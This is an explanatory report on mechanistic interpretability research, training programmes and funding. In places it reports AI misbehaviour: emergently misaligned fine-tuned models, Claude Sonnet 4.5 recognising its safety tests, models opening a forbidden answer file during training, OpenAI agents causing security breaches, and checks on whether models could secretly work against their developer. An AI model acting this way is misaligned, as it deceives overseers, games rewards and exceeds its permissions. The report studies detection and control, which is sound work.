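People shown real photographs as examples were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, and neither more parameters nor more training images helped. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. For every model, photographs helped more than artificial images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible.

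The 80 percent came from an easy version of the test, in which people chose between a pair of the most extreme images. They did much worse when the images were less extreme. So the result shows that people understood these units about equally well in all nine networks, but they may not have understood them well. It also applies only to single units in networks smaller than GPT-2 small, so we can't use it to predict how well SAEs work in a large language model.

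### Small models built to be read

OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao, who also led the company's SAE work on GPT-4, have tried training small models to be understandable, hoping that ordinary models use some of the same mechanisms. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so one concept is less likely to be spread over many neurons.

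They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as much of the model as it could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quotation needs closing, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the type of closing mark. Each of the three circuits the team studied by hand took one researcher roughly a day to work out. Neither the GPT-2 small paper nor the Chinchilla paper reports how long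 its analysis took, but both circuits were far messier.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close only one bracket when two were needed. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Few other studies have used a mechanism found in one kind of model to predict a failure in another. The shared failure doesn't prove that the dense models count brackets in the same way, since other methods could also fail on long lists.

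For more direct evidence, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. Both models had only four layers. The team changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

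Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which would cost roughly $500,000 at the GPU speed and price assumed earlier. A sparse equivalent would cost between $50 million and $500 million. Better training methods would lower this, and a dense model trained today would need less compute than GPT-3 did to reach the same level. Even so, the approach saves researchers work by spending much more on computing. The team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they say sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

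Findings from these models may also be hard to apply elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The same tests did not give comparable results on Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, which is dense. The finding failed to carry over between two small models because they differed in design.

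### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is closer than bracket counting to the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. When someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, it can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI studied this in GPT-4o with its own SAE, but anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can produce the behaviour and examine the model's internals. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) isolated a representation of general misalignment that they propose using to monitor models and reduce the problem.

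*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three such models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport. Each model answered 168 questions outside those subjects eight times, and 27, 35 and 27 percent of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. The experimenters also measured how much fine-tuning had shifted each model towards the bad answer in 50 pairs of good and bad answers. The medical and finance models had shifted towards it in all 50 pairs and the sports model in 49, and the average shifts were similar.

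All the bad answers came from the medical model, yet the other two had also learned to favour them, which suggests that the three models went wrong in a similar way. But these figures describe only behaviour, and similar behaviour can come from different circuits, as the clock and pizza networks showed for addition. The figures also compare models trained on different data, not models of different sizes. Researchers can use open-weight models to learn what emergent misalignment is and how to detect it, but these figures don't show whether a frontier model would represent it in the same way.

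### When Claude recognised the tests

In his talk, Nanda described a problem Anthropic ran into in 2025 that no small model would have revealed. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. But the model was far better than its predecessors at recognising when it was being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, so its good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

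Anthropic's solution was simple:

1. Run the model on prompts that say it is in a test, and save the activations.
2. Do the same for prompts that say it is talking to a real user.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is a direction that roughly represents being in a test.
4. Subtract that direction from the model's activations while it takes the real evaluation.

The model then seemed to stop acting as if it were being evaluated, and Anthropic could use its tests again. Computing the direction takes a few short runs of the model and doesn't require an SAE. Nanda concluded that detailed reverse engineering had contributed nothing here, and that the research was possible only because a model had become capable enough to have the problem.

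He was summarising another company's work in a short talk, so he left out the measurements that would show how well the method worked. A direction like this can also pick up other differences between the two sets of prompts. If a model behaves worse after researchers subtract the direction, they need to rule out that they have simply damaged the model. One way to check is to subtract random directions of the same size and compare the results.

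GPT-2 cannot follow instructions, let alone recognise that it is being tested, so nobody could have found evaluation awareness in it. Researchers first saw the behaviour in closed models, but Read and others soon found it in the open-weight Kimi K2.5, so an outside group with enough GPUs can now study it.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, was applied first to a closed model and within months to open ones. Anthropic introduced it in 2026 as a way to read the concepts a model is using partway through its computation, before it produces a word. On the earlier prompt about Kobe Bryant, a good lens should show "California" in the middle layers, although the model outputs only "Sacramento".

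The method rests on a piece of calculus. Suppose that h is the list of numbers in the residual stream at some middle layer and z is the list at a later layer, near the output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in z would change if someone slightly changed each number in h. Researchers compute this table at a large number of positions in ordinary text and average the results:

J = average of ∂z/∂h

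To read an activation, they multiply it by a matrix J, which estimates what the activation would contribute near the end of the model, and convert the result into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. According to the description published with *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the activation is "poised to be verbalized as" the highest-scoring words. For a model that uses 5,000 numbers per token, J has 25 million entries per layer. The 131,072-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B has almost 40 times as many parameters. The lens also produces words directly, so nobody has to label features.

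An average treats all positions equally, though some give very noisy results. To address this, Kola Ayonrinde developed a version called the J++ lens in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. It groups similar activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. Ayonrinde also changed how the Jacobians are computed, using a technique from an outside variant called the R-lens, and filtered out spurious words. The method then combines the clusters' tables into one per layer, so it works with the same software as the original. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but the company asks readers to treat the result like preliminary findings a colleague mentions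 at a lab meeting.

Anthropic did the original work on Claude, where outsiders could not check it, but it also released its code, so they could check the work on other models. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It concludes that the lens is useful but limited, and that it serves mainly as a source of hypotheses about odd behaviour. The demonstration of the J++ lens on Neuronpedia uses the same model, which takes up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter and so fits on one 80 GB GPU.

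*Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct* provides a lens for a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. A member of the public fitted it using Anthropic's code and text from Wikipedia. Its existence doesn't show that it reads the model correctly, because the calculation produces a table for any transformer. The replication at 27 billion parameters is better evidence, and suggests that the phenomenon doesn't require a frontier model, although researchers first found it in one.

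### Four kinds of question

How large a model researchers need depends on what they want to know:

| Question | Example | Model needed |
|---|---|---|
| How does a method work, and when does it mislead? | Does ablation recover a known circuit? | A toy model, or one compiled from a known program |
| Which mechanisms do many models share? | Do name movers appear at every size? | Several sizes, from millions to a few billion parameters |
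| How does a behaviour that small models lack come about? | Why does a model act differently in tests? | The smallest model that shows the behaviour |
| What is true of one deployed model? | Does Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognise its evaluations? | That model |

A small model is often better than a large one for studying methods, because researchers can know the right answer in advance, as Miller and colleagues did with their compiled transformers. Such tests don't show whether a method that passes will still work on a large model. The J-lens, the simple subtraction in Claude and the attribution method in Chinchilla all ran on large models, but no large model has a known circuit to check the results against.

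The evidence on shared mechanisms is encouraging but narrow. It mostly covers attention heads doing simple tasks in one family of models, and the Pythia circuits were studied only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers could afford to extend the comparison to a 70-billion-parameter model by using NDIF. But few developers publish models in a range of sizes trained on the same data, so a difference between a small model and a large one could come from almost any difference in their training.

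The model size needed to study behaviours that small models lack keeps falling. In the Chinchilla family, picking the letter of the correct multiple-choice answer took a model with 70 billion parameters, but soon afterwards models with about 7 billion could do it. Researchers who can wait will often be able to study a smaller, cheaper model, but safety researchers may need the answer while the first model to show the behaviour is still in use. It's also unclear how well findings from the smaller model apply to the original. For example, nobody has yet compared the mechanisms behind evaluation awareness in Claude and Kimi K2.5, and doing so would require Anthropic's cooperation.

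Learning facts about a particular deployed model depends far more on access than on the model's size. Finding out what Sonnet 4.5 represented during its tests required its weights. Anthropic's staff had them and needed only a subtraction, but a university with a thousand GPUs could not have repeated the experiment without the weights.

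## MATS and ARENA: how researchers are trained

Someone who can program in Python can learn to run the patching experiment on GPT-2 small within a few weeks. Learning which experiments are worth running takes far longer, and most people need an experienced researcher's help. ARENA is a short course that teaches the technical basics, while MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In 2026 MATS offered fewer than 6 percent of applicants a place in its summer programme, yet employers have told MATS that they lack people who can supervise new staff.

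### Learning the basics alone

Nanda's guide for newcomers, which he updated in September 2025, divides the early months into three stages:

1. Spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
3. Work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each, drop the project unless it is going very well.

In the first month, newcomers revise linear algebra, write a small transformer from scratch, and learn to use activation patching, probes and ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nanda thinks academics in particular spend too long reading papers before writing any code.

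One of his exercises gives an idea of the scale. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 small on them all, and subtracts the average activations for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones. The student then adds the difference to GPT-2's activations as it writes, which should make the text happier, and uses another model to rate whether it does. Anthropic used the same kind of subtraction to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

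Nanda says the field is unusually easy to learn alone because there is plenty of teaching material, experiments give quick results, and beginners don't need much compute. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, running one good GPU for all 200 hours would cost $500, and GPT-2 small runs on much cheaper hardware. He tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of compute, such as training cross-layer transcoders. He admits he is "incredibly biased" about the field's appeal, and he also uses the guide to invite readers to apply for his own MATS places.

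He sorts research skills by how soon a person finds out whether they did something well:

| Time to get feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting one result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up on a project; recognising a bad idea before trying it |
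| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

He says beginners should start with the skills at the top of the table and rely on other people's work for those further down, for instance by extending a published paper instead of inventing a project. Some skills are slower to learn than the table suggests. A student finds out within minutes whether code runs, but may take much longer to learn to notice when a result doesn't support their conclusion.

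Researchers call the skills that are slowest to learn "research taste", meaning the ability to judge which ideas are promising. Nanda suggests ways to learn it faster. Before meeting a mentor, a student can write down what they expect the mentor to say about each question, then compare their guesses with the mentor's answers. They can also stop reading a paper after the introduction, guess its methods and results, and read on to check.

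Language models have made studying alone easier. Nanda advises newcomers to use them to explain papers, set exercises and check the newcomers' understanding. He found his MATS trainees in 2025 much better than those from six months earlier, and he attributes a good part of the improvement to better coding models. The two groups were different people, so other explanations are possible.

He uses "learnable alone" to mean the basics and a first few projects. In the same guide, he calls a good mentor "an incredible accelerator" and tells readers to make finding one a major priority. He also warns that the curriculum prepares people for independent research, which may be enough for a university group but not for most companies, where researchers have to work in large codebases that hundreds of others are also changing. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team at Google DeepMind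 rejects otherwise promising researchers.

### What ARENA teaches

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the first stage in a classroom. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes it as a full-time course of four to five weeks in London that pays for participants' travel, accommodation and meals. Applicants need Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. The ninth course is scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026.

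Students fill in missing functions in partly written programs, then run the supplied tests to check whether their code works. In the interpretability chapters, they build a transformer similar to GPT-2, inspect its attention heads, patch activations, and use SAEs that others have trained. Callum McDougall wrote these chapters and later worked on Gemma Scope 2.

ARENA publishes all of this material free on GitHub, so people can study it without a classroom place. Those who study at home don't get the teachers, the classmates or the five weeks free of other work. Finishing the exercises doesn't make someone a researcher either, because each one has a known answer.

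### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on one research project, mostly in Berkeley or London. The programme covers seven areas, including policy and biosecurity, so only some of its fellows and mentors work on interpretability. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the programme's largest group yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* reported 98 fellows and 57 mentors.

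Fellows work 40 hours a week and meet their mentor for at least one hour of that. Over 12 weeks, they work 480 hours and may get as little as 12 hours of the mentor's time. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor can suggest a project, point out that someone has already done it, find the flaw in an exciting result and tell the student to stop. These are mostly skills from the bottom half of Nanda's table. A MATS research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and practical problems.

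For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of compute, housing and food. In summer 2026, the stipend was $15,000 and the compute budget was $12,000. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $24,000 buys 9,600 hours, enough to run nearly five GPUs around the clock for 12 weeks or to keep Llama 405B loaded on sixteen GPUs for 25 days. This is far more compute than a student with one graphics card has, but far less than was needed to train Gemma Scope.

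When MATS advertised its autumn 2026 programme, it wrote that over 80 percent of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 and $8,000 of compute a month.

### Who gets in

The most detailed admissions figures come from an unsigned series of analyses, apparently written to help MATS redesign its selection. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers for summer 2026:

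| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one mentor group ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screen, and language models also graded the applications that passed it. For empirical research, which had 1,683 applicants, the overall score was

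0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical skill score was weighted 50 percent machine-learning engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was in a distant field, which put career-changers at a disadvantage. It passed roughly the top 600 applicants on to mentors. MATS chose that cut-off to give mentors a manageable number of applications, so applicants who missed it weren't necessarily unsuitable.

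Applications are also weak evidence of how well someone will do. MATS (2026), the overview of the series, compared earlier fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive programmes, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variance in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with the mentors' ratings. This may be partly because people with low scores rarely got in, so the fellows' scores didn't vary much. The ratings are also flawed, because mentors who liked a fellow tended to rate everything about that person highly.

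Interpretability mentors gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skill when they ranked applicants. Mentors in AI control, which aims to limit the harm a misbehaving model can do, cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Mathematics made up only 7 percent of the central score (0.35 × 0.20), so the score may have excluded some applicants interpretability mentors would have wanted.

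Most fellows who finish seem to stay in the field. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In a 2024 MATS survey, 49 percent of the 72 alumni who replied were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, either unpaid or on grants. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those still in the field may have been more likely to do so.

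Neither figure measures how much MATS contributed, because people who can beat more than 2,000 other applicants might have found work anyway. In 2024, MATS staff wrote that identifying talent "does a lot of the heavy lifting", since few people can learn to do research from scratch in ten weeks. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, such as the 63 on the waiting list for summer 2026, would be a fairer test.

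### Nanda's trainees

Nanda runs his own selection, which includes a training period that other mentors don't offer. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, for the round that closed in August 2025 he planned to admit about 32 people to a five-week online programme, then choose about eight of them for the 12-week research phase. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced another online phase of the same length and size for February 2026.

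This lets him judge people on five weeks of work as well as their applications. In an earlier group, five of his eight fellows started with little interpretability experience, and he thought they were doing very well halfway through. In his experience, beginners can often publish at a leading conference within a few months. But he picks the people he finds most promising, so the average beginner is unlikely to do the same.

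MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through central scoring. Mentors later ranked five of the nine who passed and eight of the fourteen who failed, nearly the same share. The sample is very small, and some of the rankings may have been Nanda's own, but he was clearly choosing people whom the central score would have rejected.

By 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows, a large number for a field he had estimated at a couple of hundred people. One was Joseph Bloom. According to MATS, Bloom studied computational biology and statistics, maintained TransformerLens, wrote SAELens and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. His career shows that public software can be a useful credential, though most fellows won't have built tools that the rest of the field uses.

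Training capacity can grow if former fellows go on to teach. Nanda tells newcomers not to email famous researchers, because he answers requests for help by telling people to apply to MATS. He recommends writing to recent members of his team and to papers' first authors, who get fewer emails and have more time. Arthur Conmy, who worked on both Gemma Scope releases, has his own MATS group and interviews people from Nanda's online phase whom Nanda could not take.

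### Anthropic fellows and doctoral students

The Anthropic Fellows Program, which produced the J++ lens, lets outsiders do research with the company's staff. Places are even scarcer than at MATS. Larkin cites an estimate from a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic accepted about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants, or a little over 30 people. The estimate in the same post for other selective full-time programmes was 3 to 10 percent. People often apply to several programmes at once, so adding up the rejections would overstate how many people get into none.

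University groups train fewer people at a time than MATS or ARENA, but for much longer. Nanda lists a dozen groups as good places for interpretability research, including David Bau's at Northeastern, Yonatan Belinkov's at the Technion and Mor Geva's at Tel Aviv. A doctorate takes four to six years, so a student has time to pursue a question that no company would fund and to learn how to set a research direction.

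Nanda, who has no doctorate, thinks getting one is often a bad choice. Pay is low, the pressure to publish can discourage honesty about a paper's weaknesses, and a bad supervisor can make a student miserable. But he thinks the choice of supervisor matters more than the choice between university and industry. He advises students to choose a supervisor who has time for them over a famous one, and to consider leaving if a better opportunity comes up.

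### What employers said they lacked

MATS has twice asked employers who they need to hire. Both times it asked about AI safety in general, so the answers apply only roughly to interpretability. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) drew on 31 interviews with researchers, managers and funders. It tested a common claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders, and found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate".

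Jones and colleagues divided researchers into three types. Connectors develop new theories and research agendas, and choose experiments on that basis. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. Jones and colleagues give Nanda and Olah as examples. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part but are most useful as managers and communicators. The types become less distinct as people gain experience.

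Most employers wanted iterators, preferably experienced ones. The large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and needed people to run them. Small organisations rarely wanted another connector, because they were usually already pursuing a founder's ideas. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers, because their founders could no longer manage everyone.

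A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Potential founders have no employer to request them. Jones and colleagues agreed that they had mostly left founders out.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with part of the ranking for the large companies, writing that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire because a lack of them was likely to limit its growth. One of the report's authors replied with a rough estimate that a manager makes it possible to hire 5 to 10 more iterators and accounts for perhaps half of their output, so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. A growing organisation therefore needs fewer managers than iterators, even though each manager matters more.

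MATS's next survey found a sharper shortage of senior people. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They described many talented juniors and too few people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. So organisations look for people who need almost no supervision, and most beginners cannot get the jobs where they would learn to work independently.

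The managers found research taste the hardest skill to develop and had trouble recognising it in applicants. They put more trust in a reference from a researcher they knew than in interviews or publications. Academic references were little help because, as one manager put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Three months at a fellowship was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision.

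Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the contrast between them may not reflect a real change. MATS is also funded to supply researchers, which gives it an incentive to find that the field needs them. But its finding that junior researchers are plentiful would weaken the case for a program of its size.

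### Mentors, supervisors and jobs

Despite the mentoring shortage, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors in summer 2025, and MATS used 57. By summer 2026 it had 100 mentors, an increase of 75 percent, while the number of fellows grew by 22 percent. Many researchers are evidently willing to mentor someone for an hour a week for three months. Some of the 115 applicants may have been unsuitable, and MATS has described using a panel of 12 advisers to review mentor applications. Money and housing also limit how many fellows it can take.

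Supervising an employee is a much larger commitment than mentoring. A mentor can suggest a project and drop it if it fails, but an employer has to find useful work for a new researcher for years. MATS can therefore recruit more mentors without doing much to reduce the shortage that Teichman's interviewees described.

Trained people could be left without jobs even if every organisation had enough managers. Some large organisations told Teichman that they had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. Interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it.

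### Does the field attract too many people?

Nanda trains newcomers even though, according to Wiblin, he thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other safety research. In his guide, he advises readers who care mainly about safety to consider AI control and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on work that people struggle to check. He thinks both are neglected by comparison.

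He also thinks newcomers crowd into the wrong parts of interpretability. They read well-known papers and start similar projects after the field has moved on. He counts toy models of arithmetic, including his own grokking work, as a past fad, and thinks small improvements to SAEs are becoming another. Researchers have already found many circuits like the name-prediction one in GPT-2, so a new circuit now makes a worthwhile paper only if it reveals something deeper. He makes an exception for practice projects, which don't have to be original.

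A reader of the 2024 MATS report argued more generally that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably solved most of the easy problems, so each extra iterator adds less than the one before. Employers may still want to hire another iterator, but that person might do more good elsewhere. The reader allowed that hiring more could make sense if powerful AI is close and the field needs usable results quickly.

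One of the report's authors replied that the field was far from that point. Interviewees often said they wanted 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The author thought each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and money. The author would raise the reader's figure of 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude, to at least tens of thousands of people.

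The reply is persuasive about employers' backlogs but not about that number. An experiment that a team wants to run may not be worth running, and Nanda's examples of fads suggest that researchers often keep going after the most useful work is done. The extra iterators also couldn't do the work until there were enough managers.

The author accepted that adding more of the same kind of researcher brings diminishing returns, and guessed that in interpretability, five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would achieve more than 30 iterators. If that is even roughly right, a training programme could help the field more by producing one good manager than another 20 people to run experiments.

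Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the easiest opportunity for people trying to build up the field. Jones and colleagues found that organisations often successfully hired experienced managers from other industries who had little background in AI safety. They could find no similar outside supply of connectors, who learn mainly through years of argument with other researchers. Larkin lists a newer MATS Residency for people who already have their own research agenda. It employs up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months.

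## Goodfire and the AI companies: who pays for the work

More than half of the 122 full-time interpretability jobs in McAleese's count are at two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire. Goodfire is a San Francisco start-up that does interpretability research and sells the resulting tools and expertise. It raised $200 million in two rounds, and then OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. By comparison, the public grant that funds NDIF, the shared service for studying large models, is $9 million.

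### Two rounds of investment

Goodfire raised $50 million in a Series A funding round in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. According to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information, puts Anthropic's investment at $1 million, which would be 2 percent of the round.

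The Series B followed in February 2026. Goodfire announced it in PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*. If that valuation includes the new money, investors paid $150 million for 12 percent of the company. The investment firm B Capital led the round, and Salesforce's investment arm and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, joined it, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). (The headline gives the wrong amount, but the article has the right one.)

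At the time of the Series A, Goodfire's main product was Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect a model's concepts and change its behaviour. Some customers want to learn science from their models. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, used Goodfire's tools on its DNA model, Evo 2. Goodfire also examined a model built by the company Prima Mente and reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire describes this as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large model, though it made that claim while announcing new funding.

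Goodfire said it would spend its Series B on research as well as the next version of its product and partnerships in life sciences and AI agents. McAleese estimated that Goodfire had 29 full-time equivalent staff in 2025, so its Series A came to about $1.7 million per person.

Even with this money, Goodfire tests new ideas on fairly small models. In November 2026 it published a way to discourage models from cheating during training, which Booth described in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire's method adds a probe that detects signs of cheating in the model's activations, and penalises the model for them.

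Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier ones. Thomas Fel, a co-author of the work, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probe more reliable. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such trend for single units in image classifiers. Goodfire uses probes on different kinds of models, so the prediction may still hold, but the company needs to test it at larger scale.

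### Amodei's appeal for more researchers

In April 2025, the month of Goodfire's Series A, Amodei published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which asks companies, academics and governments to speed up interpretability. He describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years researchers will have a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, but he thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

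He urged other AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into the field. He said Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and aimed for it to detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic also hoped to profit from the work, especially in industries where customers value explanations, such as mortgage lending, where lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions. He added that competitors who disliked the prospect of Anthropic profiting should invest more themselves.

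He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making such tests compulsory, because nobody yet knew what a law should require. He also supported export controls on chips to China, arguing that a lead of one or two years would let democracies delay the most powerful systems slightly while interpretability matured. Anthropic would benefit commercially from controls that slow its Chinese competitors. None of his proposals involved government funding for the research.

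Amodei told academics and independent researchers that the field needed many more of them. He wrote that the field resembles basic science and that "many parts of it can be studied without needing huge computational resources". He particularly encouraged neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network far more easily than from a brain. In a footnote he complained of "substantial cultural resistance" in academia. He cited secondhand reports that a major machine-learning conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on flimsy grounds, but acknowledged that they might not be true.

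The work on modular addition and GPT-2 small supports what he says about compute. His own long-term goal is much more expensive. He writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet (most of them dead) and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 grows with the number of features to the power of 1.65. If Claude follows the same trend, going from 34 million features to a billion would multiply the compute by

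(1,000,000,000 / 34,000,000)^1.65 ≈ 265

and that covers only one place in the model. An academic can improve the methods on a small model, but only a company or a very large public project could afford to apply them on this scale. A cheaper method might also make the full catalogue unnecessary. Anthropic's test for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed only one direction.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

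OpenAI turned to Goodfire after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with the start-up several times over the summer. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

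According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's management thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers, and the two companies never agreed on a sale. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks.

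Even if Goodfire's staff had tripled since McAleese's estimate, $5 billion would have been more than $55 million per employee. OpenAI would also have been buying software and business relationships, but it cared about particular people. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI.

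### Goodfire researchers inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would bring in researchers from Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to monitor OpenAI's models during training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it.

OpenAI gives assessors different materials depending on the task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Checkpoints let interpretability researchers see when an unwanted feature or circuit develops, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Goodfire will also receive signals from inside training runs.

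OpenAI presents all four projects as independent evaluations, but its own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings. Goodfire plans to publish some of these findings during the project. Apollo's project is closer to an audit. Six researchers will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

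The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that Goodfire's part looked "a lot like" contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because nobody had explained what "deep access" meant. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

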